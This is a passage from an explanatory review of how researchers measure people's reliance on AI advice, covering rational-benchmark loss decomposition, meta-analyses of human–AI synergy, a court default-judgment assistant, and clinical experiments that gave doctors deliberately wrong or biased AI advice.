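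The same thing happens in the 100-case example, where the person scored 74% with advice and the AI alone scored 80%. The person made 14 errors by accepting wrong advice and 12 by rejecting right advice. Accepting every recommendation would have raised their score to 80%, even though it would also have raised their over-reliance rate from 70% to 100%. A researcher who saw that the over-reliance rate was 70% and the under-reliance rate only 15% might instead try to make the person more sceptical.

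Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman argue that the conventional definition mixes up two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right, or they may know this and still choose badly on individual cases. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, so accepting wrong advice counts the same whether the two answers were almost equally likely to be right or the person's own answer was far more likely to be. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same cases.

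### The rational decision-maker

The rational decision-maker sees the case, the person's unaided answer and the AI's recommendation, and must choose one of the two answers. The decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right on cases of that kind, but not which is right this time.

Suppose the cases in the example are images, and anyone can see whether an image is clear or blurred. The 40 disagreements divide as follows:

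| Image | Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 28 | 26 | 2 | AI |
| Blurred | 12 | 4 | 8 | Person |

The framework then defines these quantities:

- The reliance level, γ, is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. In symbols, γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H), where a is the final answer, y^AI the AI's and y^H the person's unaided one. This is the switch fraction, 22/40 or 0.55.
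- The rational baseline, R∅, is the best expected score from always using the same source. It is the higher of 60 and 80, so 80.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the best expected score from choosing a source case by case. Following the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones gives 50 + 26 + 8 = 84.
- The value of rational complementation, Δ = R − R∅, is what this case-by-case choice adds. Here it is 4 points.
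- The benchmark at the observed reliance level, Rᵐ(γ), is the best expected score for a rational decision-maker who has to accept the same share of conflicting advice as the person did.
- Behavioural performance, B, is the person's actual score, 74.

The appropriate reliance level is that of the rational decision-maker, 28/40 or 0.70. The person's level is 0.55, so they rely on the AI too little. This conclusion agrees with the comparison with the AI alone and removes the contradiction.

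### Dividing the shortfall

The person scored 10 points below the benchmark. To see how much of this came from accepting too little advice, we can consider a rational decision-maker who can accept advice only 22 times. They would accept it only on clear images and expect to be right about 20.4 times (22 × 26/28). The person's own answers would be right about 0.4 times on the other six clear images and 8 times on the blurred ones. Adding the 50 cases where both sources were right gives about 78.9 correct decisions.

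The person therefore lost about 5.1 points (84 − 78.9) by accepting too little advice and 4.9 points (78.9 − 74) by accepting it on the wrong cases. The framework divides both figures by Δ:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = 5.1 / 4 ≈ 1.3

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = 4.9 / 4 ≈ 1.2

Together they come to 2.5, so the person lost two and a half times what the best use of both sources could have added to the AI alone. A total below 1 would mean the person had outperformed both sources. Dividing by Δ puts experiments on a common scale, but when Δ is close to zero, even a trivial shortfall becomes a very large loss, so researchers should also report the shortfall in points.

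The two losses may need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss would require helping them see that the AI fails on blurred images. As Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman acknowledge, most remedies will probably change both losses. Discrimination loss can also arise because people misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own, and the framework does not separate these two causes.

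Measuring losses in points shows whether a wrong reliance level matters. In the example, accepting 26 recommendations instead of the ideal 28 lowers the expected score by 1.7 points, but accepting 30 lowers it by only 0.7, because the AI is right on a third of the blurred images. If both sources were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, all reliance levels would give the same expected score.

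### Three experiments reanalysed

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, by Lai and Tan, used a text classifier that identified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 87% accuracy. People are right about half the time on this task, no better than guessing. Showing them the classifier's prediction and its accuracy raised their own accuracy to roughly 73%, a relative increase of about 46%.

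In the reanalysis, every group that saw the classifier's verdict scored below the classifier alone. The benchmark at their observed reliance levels was also below the classifier's score, because people had rejected so much advice that even a perfect choice of which recommendations to accept could not have made up for it. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the classifier's score. People who guess have little to contribute, because the classifier is still right 87% of the time when they disagree with it. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone.

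They also compared two ways of presenting the classifier's prediction, one with a heatmap of influential words and one with a statement of the classifier's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar for both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise when the classifier was likely to be better than they were. It is hard to see how it could have, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review.

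A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues was a better test, because the AI was about as accurate as the participants. On multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted more advice than was ideal, but trusting the AI less overall would have improved their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the best achievable performance was discrimination loss, because they misjudged which advice to accept.

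The third reanalysis concerns a 2021 experiment in which Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found that answering before seeing the AI's advice made no clear difference to accuracy. In the reanalysis, the reliance of people who answered first was closer to the appropriate level, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. This resembles the results from the veterinary radiologists, who seemed to stick to their first answers.

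Participants gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and in the reanalysis they scored higher with probabilities. The scoring rule may explain much of this. It subtracts the squared error from 1, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.75, while someone whose yes-or-no predictions are right 65% of the time scores 0.65. Comparing people with and without AI on the same type of answer avoids this problem. People with AI gave better probability estimates than people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were no better.

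### When every case is unique

In the example, the clear and blurred images each occur many times, so a researcher can count how often the AI is right on each kind. But every hotel review is worded differently, and an experiment may contain no other case like it. The framework therefore estimates upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

For the upper bound, the researcher treats each unique case as a separate kind and uses the data to see whether the person or the AI was right on it. The rational decision-maker then resolves every disagreement correctly. In the example, this raises the benchmark from 84 to 90 and the appropriate reliance level from 0.70 to 0.75. With only 22 acceptances, the rational decision-maker would score 82, so the person would have lost 8 points to poor reliance and 8 to poor discrimination. Meeting this standard requires hindsight and is equivalent to getting perfect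 RAIR and RSR scores.

To estimate the lower bound, the researcher groups similar cases with a clustering algorithm and assumes that the rational decision-maker knows only which group a case belongs to. With a single group, the benchmark in the example is 80, the same as the baseline. Separating clear images from blurred ones raises it to 84. Finer groups can raise it further, but very small ones begin to reflect chance patterns in the data, so the researcher works out the best choices on part of the data and tests them on the rest. Apart from sampling error, the true benchmark cannot be lower than this estimate, because a rational decision-maker with more detailed information could always ignore the extra detail.

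Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman used the upper bound for their main results. This could have exaggerated discrimination loss in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because the bound is calculated in hindsight and includes errors that nobody could have foreseen. But when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with grouped cases, discrimination loss was still the main problem.

Neither calculation allows the rational decision-maker to give a correct answer that both sources missed. A person who reconsiders after seeing the advice can find one, and may also notice something about a case that the researcher did not record. For numerical estimates, the best answer is often a mixture of the two sources' answers, so researchers need a different benchmark, such as the best weight of advice.

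### How much the advice had to offer

Guo, Wu and colleagues later dropped the restriction to two answers in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They trained a model to predict the truth from whatever information they wanted to study, and tested it on cases it had not seen. The value of the information is how much it improves the best achievable score over knowing only how common each outcome is.

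They applied this to 5,524 people's judgments of whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information available, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments people made with the AI contained only about 30%. Consistent overconfidence or excess caution alone can't explain this loss, because the model can correct for a consistent bias.

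An AI's accuracy does not show how much it can add to a person's judgment. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AI models whose average errors were nearly the same, 14.3% and 14.5%. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so participants could not interpret them, and the other used only features participants understood. Participants' errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the model that used the disguised features and by 6.0 with the other, a small difference in the expected direction.

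*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people can do alone. It defines the effect of advice as the most it could add to people's own information, minus a behavioural penalty for using it imperfectly. If the person in the 100-case example could do no better than 60 alone, the advice could add 24 points, but the penalty is 10, so the actual gain is 14. Advice makes people's decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the possible gain.

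In their model, the penalty comes from correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor who initially gives a disease a 50% chance sees a test result and raises the probability to 80%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 80%. The doctor has learned nothing new, but if they treat the report as separate evidence, they will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 and arrive at about 94%. A weak AI whose information partly overlaps with the person's can therefore make decisions worse, while a stronger one adds enough new information to outweigh the penalty. When the overlap is high, a person with AI assistance never does better than the better of the two working alone. These results are theoretical and assume that people do not learn to use the advice better.

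### What participants could have known

To reach 84 in the example, the person would need to know that the AI is right in 26 of 28 disagreements on clear images but only 4 of 12 on blurred ones. If the researcher neither tells them this nor gives them practice cases to learn it from, we cannot expect them to choose as the rational decision-maker does. In that case, the 10-point shortfall still shows how much better their decisions could have been, but it is not evidence of biased reasoning.

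Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make this a general requirement in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. Before calling behaviour biased, researchers should check that a rational person could have worked out the best decision from what participants saw. Participants also need to know how the researcher will score their answers, since otherwise they may be pursuing different goals. Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

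### Grading the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already proposed separating good decisions from lucky ones. Fok and Weld call the conventional approach outcome-graded reliance, because it judges acceptance by whether the advice proved right. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, accepting advice is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If someone who is right 60% of the time accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the advice is wrong, accepting it counts as a mistake only under outcome grading.

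They also object that outcome grading can give identical decisions opposite grades. Two loan applicants have the same details, and the AI recommends lending to both. One repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who accepted both recommendations is graded as having relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, despite having no way to tell the applicants apart.

One difficulty in grading strategies is deciding what information the expectation should use. In the 100-case example, someone who knows only the two sources' past accuracy should always follow the AI and will score 80. Someone who also uses the difference between clear and blurred images can score 84. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who leave automatic exposure on but override it in snow, where they know it errs. What the AI advises can also be useful information, for example when a tool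 rarely raises false alarms but often misses real problems. Researchers who make different assumptions about what information people could have used will set different standards for the same decisions.

Outcome grading probably remains common partly because it requires only the right answers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used RAIR and nine used RSR.

Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake scores 55%. Both always choose the better source, so their reliance is equally good when graded by outcome,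 and would be when graded by strategy too.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, arguing that information can be useful just by being correlated with the truth. In the example, blur changes the odds enough to make a different choice worthwhile, even though it does not show whether the AI's answer is right.

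### Reliance and accuracy without a first answer

When people see the AI's advice together with the case, they give no first answer from which researchers can calculate a reliance level. For choices between two options, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers can still learn from the AI's accuracy, people's final accuracy and their adherence, which is the share of all recommendations they accept.

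Overriding an AI's advice corrects the answer if the advice was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, a person can correct at most 20 answers. Someone who overrides more than 40 recommendations must introduce more than 20 errors, so a person whose adherence is below 60% cannot beat the AI. In general, the threshold is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, or 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time. There is no such threshold for accepting too much advice, because a person who overrides only one recommendation can still beat the AI if that recommendation was wrong.

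Schoeffer and colleagues also score the quality of reliance, Q, which is 0 when final accuracy is the worst possible at a given level of adherence and 1 when it is the best possible. The person in the 100-case example accepted 82 recommendations and overrode 18. They would have decided 98 cases correctly if all 18 overridden recommendations had been wrong, and 62 if all 18 had been right. They actually decided 74 correctly, so their Q is (74 − 62)/(98 − 62), or 0.33.

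Schoeffer and colleagues recommend Q for comparing studies, but the Q that random overriding would produce depends on the AI's accuracy, which varies from study to study. They calculate a Q of 0.29 for one group in a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, and 0.53 for a group without explanations in their own experiment. Random overriding would have produced about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. The first group therefore did slightly worse than chance and the second somewhat better, and part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in these chance values.

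They define over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy, because a person who could recognise every error would accept exactly the right recommendations. By this definition, the person in the example over-relies slightly, with 82% adherence against 80% AI accuracy, but accepts too little advice by the rational benchmark. The rational decision-maker would accept 88 recommendations (the 60 on which both sources agree and the 28 on clear images) and would count as over-relying even more. Adherence equal to the AI's accuracy is a sensible target only for people who can tell which recommendations are wrong.

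People who cannot tell when the AI is wrong may still beat it by luck. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations at random and overrides the other 3, they have an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. More cases do not always remove the problem. If an AI is right on 60 of 100 cases, someone who overrides five recommendations at random has a 31% chance of beating it, because only three of the five have to be wrong.

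## Comparing people who use AI with the AI alone

The person in the 100-case example scores 60 alone and 74 with advice, while the AI scores 80 alone. Whether the combination looks like a success depends on which score the researcher compares the 74 with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two comparisons:

- Augmentation means that people with AI beat people alone. Here the difference is 74 − 60, or plus 14.
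- Synergy means that people with AI beat the better of people alone and the AI alone. Here the difference is 74 − 80, or minus 6.

A paper could truthfully report that AI raised accuracy by 14 points without mentioning that the AI would have scored 6 points higher with nobody involved. (Some papers call synergy "complementarity" or "complementary team performance".)

Augmentation is the more useful measure when nobody would let the AI decide alone. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studied annotators on a task whose stakes were too high to leave to the AI, so the relevant comparison was with people working alone. The researchers also tested for synergy and found it, with annotators raising one AI's score from 93.4% to 96.9% and another's from 90.9% to 96.8%. If an organisation could run the AI unattended, it also needs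 to know whether adding a person improves the result.

### What a fair AI-alone score needs

The researcher should give people alone, the AI alone and people with AI the same cases and mark them against the same correct answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this part of its formal definition. In an experiment on managing stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) kept customer demand and deliveries the same in all conditions. People with a language model scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the two comparison conditions. But the people working without the language model saw recommendations from a conventional inventory algorithm, as did the language model, so the result shows what people and the language model add to each other when both already have that help.

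The AI tested alone should also have the same information as the AI that gives the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model could search the web and run code when it wrote suggestions for participants, but the paper describes the model tested alone as having only its trained knowledge. If so, web search could explain part of any advantage that people with AI have over the AI alone.

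The comparison also depends on scoring rules, including how researchers combine repeated answers. In the same study, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and used its most common answer, which was right 68.9% of the time. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time, and a majority vote among three people was right 49.9% of the time, so the AI led individuals by 25 percentage points and groups of three by 19.

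An AI-alone score applies only to one model version with one set of instructions, so researchers should report both. They should also write the instructions using different cases from the ones they score, because otherwise the AI has an unfair advantage. Synergy can go from positive to negative with a newer model, even if people behave as before, because the AI-alone score they have to beat is higher.

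The cases should not be selected to make the AI wrong more often than usual. In their hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half the classifier's advice was wrong. Participants who saw highlighted words were more accurate than the classifier on those reviews, but far less accurate than the classifier usually is. Neither comparison shows how accurate people using the classifier would be on ordinary reviews.

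Less deliberate choices can have a similar effect. The diverse-tasks study excluded one set of factual questions from its main analysis because the AI got 98% of them right, leaving almost nothing for people to improve. The exclusion makes sense for studying how people and AI might combine, but including those questions would have raised the AI's score from 69% to about 74%.

### The better of two noisy scores

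To measure synergy, researchers compare the score of people using AI with the higher of the scores that people and the AI got alone. The higher of two measured scores tends to be too high. Suppose a person and an AI would each score 70% over an unlimited number of cases, but chance shifts each measured score by about 3 points (the standard error). The benchmark is then whichever score had the more favorable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the benchmark averages 70 + 3/√π, or about 71.7%. If people using the AI also have a true score of 70%, they will appear to score about 1.7 points below the benchmark on average.

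This bias shrinks quickly as the true scores move apart, because chance then rarely changes which one is higher. With a true gap of 6 points, the bias is below 0.2 points. Using the same cases for both sources also reduces it, since an unusually hard set will lower both scores.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people who use AI with people alone and with the AI alone, and claiming synergy only if the people who use AI beat both. They can also use earlier data to decide which of the two is the better benchmark. That removes the upward bias, but if they choose the weaker one by mistake, the benchmark will be too easy to beat.

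The bias works against synergy, so it cannot explain a positive result such as the one in the inventory experiment. The researchers resampled that experiment's participants to check the 0.05 lead and found it very unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.0001). But they used only three sequences of customer demand, so the result may not hold for other markets.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. In October 2026, the same researchers released an automated update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis.

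| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64, from 370 effects | 0.53, from 1,955 effects |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23, from 370 effects | −0.35, from 171 effects |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On average, AI helped people, but people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The change in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that this gap is growing, because the confidence intervals overlap and the studies differ.

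The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g lets researchers combine accuracy, speed and quality ratings, but it does not translate directly into percentage points.

One reason is that participants' scores vary less when each person judges more cases. In the 100-case example, the shortfall was 6 points. If people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, g is about −0.5 when each person judges 15 cases, because chance adds a lot of variation to the scores. With 500 cases per person, g is about −1.1, although the loss of accuracy is the same. The experiments in the 2024 analysis ranged from about 15 images per person to 500, and its statistical model did not correct for this difference.

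Choosing the better score probably explains only a small part of the negative average. With 50 participants per group and equally noisy scores, this choice introduces a bias of at most about 0.08 on this scale.

#### When people and AI did better together

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. It averaged −0.54 when the AI was better and 0.46 when people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is still less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its advice.

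Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler reason is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and a person who ignores the AI falls below the better of the two only when the AI is the better one.

Synergy also varied by type of task, averaging −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for tasks in which people create something, such as writing. The difference was statistically significant, but the positive average came from only 34 effects and could have been due to chance.

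In the 2026 update, both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Augmentation was also greater when the AI was better than people alone. Chance could explain part of that pattern, because if people alone happen to score low, the AI looks superior and the improvement looks larger.

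#### How far to trust the averages

Results varied widely between experiments. I², the estimated share of variation not due to sampling error, was above 90% for both measures in both analyses. In the 2024 analysis, 140 of the 315 effects from decision tasks that could be scored for accuracy showed positive synergy. A negative average is therefore a poor predictor of the result for any particular tool.

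In the 2026 update, only 171 of the 1,955 effects (about 9%) had an AI-alone score. They came from 54 experiments, and excluding eight outliers changed the average from −0.35 to −0.20. These experiments may not represent the rest. Researchers can score an AI alone only if it can complete the whole task, so the subset probably favours tasks at which AI is strong. Subtracting one average from the other is also wrong, because 0.53 and −0.35 come from different sets of studies.

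The augmentation figure may be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as they would if journals were more likely to publish successes. Neither analysis found clear signs of this for synergy.

AI agents carried out the 2026 search, read the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A second AI, from a different company, checked another 30 per stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if it missed no wrong numbers in those 30 papers, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain some. The two AIs could also make the same mistakes, so an independent human audit would be more convincing.

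### Reviewing court judgments

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule against them by default, but staff still have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a case meets each requirement and links its explanation to passages in the court documents.

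The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. They used 20 cases to develop the assistant and kept 168 others for testing. The table shows each group's accuracy over 204 reviews. Its last column is calculated from the number of defects in those cases.

| Requirement | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Approving every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
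| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
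| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% |

The average augmentation is 5.3 points, and students with the assistant took about a quarter less time per requirement. Synergy is about 1 point. Students with the assistant outscored the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by 1 to 3 points, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this lead was statistically significant. The lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the correct answers, which were decided by a majority vote of three trained law students. On five of the requirements, pairs of these law students disagreed in 3% to 12% of cases.

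The last column shows a bigger problem with using accuracy here. Defects were so rare that someone who approved everything without reading it would have been as accurate as the students who used the assistant, while catching none of the defects. The time limit made this worse, because after ten minutes the website marked any requirement a student had not finished as satisfied, which was usually correct. That rule did not apply to the AI.

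Students caught 67 of the 89 defects in the reviews when working alone and 75 with the assistant. The number of valid requirements they wrongly rejected fell from about 144 to about 76. The assistant reduced both kinds of error, but mostly false alarms. The comparison with the AI alone covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a student using the assistant catches more defects than the assistant alone, which is probably what a court would most want to know.

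### Questions across many fields

In the diverse-tasks study, people and GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects such as science, long stories and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. In the main test of 952 questions, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of unaided people.

On the 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two leading answers with short explanations raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. This is augmentation of 9.9 points and synergy of 0.6 points. The synergy is far too small to establish with 122 questions. Even if it is real, having people answer these questions with help and the AI answer the other 830 would raise accuracy over the full test by less than 0.1 points.

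Most of the benefit came on questions the AI got right, where AI help raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 26 points if the two estimates are independent. Synergy still depends on the questions the AI got wrong, because those are the only ones where people can do better than the AI alone.

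The possible gain over the AI alone was limited because unaided people were right and the AI wrong on only 85 of the 952 questions. If someone had always known which answer to use, accuracy would have been 77.8%. The researchers used the AI's and people's stated confidence to choose between their answers and reached only 69.3%. The AI was usually confident on the 85 questions too, so this method used its wrong answer on 76 of them.

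*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also found that combining human and AI answers in image classification helps less when their errors overlap. The gain was 4.2% when the correlation between their errors was below a calculated threshold, and a statistically insignificant 0.3% when it was above.

The court assistant had a better chance of producing synergy because students were only about 4 points behind it on average and could check its recommendations against the passages it cited. In the diverse-tasks study, lay people used a stronger AI on questions where checking an answer could take as much work as finding one. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and a better model could change either result.

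### Whether to remove the person

A synergy of −6 means that the AI alone would have scored 6 points higher on those cases, by that measure. This is a good reason to question the current arrangement, especially if the person's time is expensive, but it does not by itself show that the AI should decide alone.

The AI alone may make fewer errors than people using it but cause more harm, because some errors are more serious than others. Suppose the AI alone makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and five of them do ten times as much harm as the others. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the total is 15 + 5 × 10, or 65. If people with AI make 26 errors in the same cases but only one is serious, the total is 25 + 10, or 35. Removing the person would nearly double the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the harm errors cause, and note that people may still be worth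 involving if they prevent rare but very damaging mistakes.

The result also covers only the cases in the experiment. A person may add little on routine cases but notice when a document is missing or a case is unlike anything in the test. A researcher would have to include enough unusual cases to measure this. Without that evidence, the claim that people catch such problems is no better supported than the claim that they are unnecessary. A person may also be needed to take legal responsibility or to satisfy a right to a human decision, whatever the scores are.

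Negative synergy can also come from a poor division of work. In the 100-case example, the rational benchmark of 84 shows that the person could have improved on the AI's result. An organisation could give the person only the cases where they are more reliable than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI classified the images it was predicted to judge better than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

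## Clinical experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Hospitals that use AI for diagnosis usually leave the final decision to a doctor, partly so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. To test whether doctors do catch them, researchers deliberately add errors to the advice. They use stored images and written cases because wrong advice could harm a patient in treatment.

### Mammograms with a suggested category

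Radiologists sort mammograms into categories on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the category helps determine next steps such as routine screening or a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

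The table shows the results for those 40 mammograms. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher, RSNA. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Average years | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
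|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines any gain from right suggestions with any loss from wrong ones. The study cannot separate the two because it did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20.

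Inexperienced radiologists may have followed right and wrong suggestions equally often. They accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and incorrectly rated 80.2% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Some of those incorrect ratings may have differed from the suggested ones, so they accepted at most 80.2% of the wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists had some ability to tell the two apart, accepting 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones. Because the inexperienced group also rejected a fifth of the right suggestions, they averaged 62% over the 40 mammograms, less than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

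The ten right suggestions at the start made the system look credible. A radiologist who noticed that all ten were right, and knew nothing else about the system, could reasonably have expected it to be right about 92% of the time afterwards (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). It was right only 70% of the time, so by Collins's argument, following it too often may have been reasonable. Radiologists would probably have been more resistant to a tool that made a mistake early on, as participants were in Kahr and colleagues' experiment on legal cases.

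*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. Radiologists would also find a real tool's errors harder to catch if they occurred mainly on images that are ambiguous to radiologists too, and easier to catch if they were mistakes no person would make. Sánchez concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm it would do in routine screening.

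### A model trained to be biased

Jabbour and colleagues trained models to give wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. Two cases came without AI predictions, six with them, and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

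Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

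Without AI, clinicians made the right judgment 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports how this changed with each kind of model, in percentage points:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, most of the damage came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Heatmaps did little to prevent it, even though they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

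Unlike the mammogram experiment, this one has an unaided score, so the gains and losses can be separated. But the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones. The 11.3 points is also the loss from using a biased model, which may differ from the loss from a wrong prediction. A model that predicts pneumonia from age will be right about some 80-year-olds, so clinicians may have lost more than 11.3 points on the judgments where it was wrong.

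### Errors in a language model's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive unmodified recommendations and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

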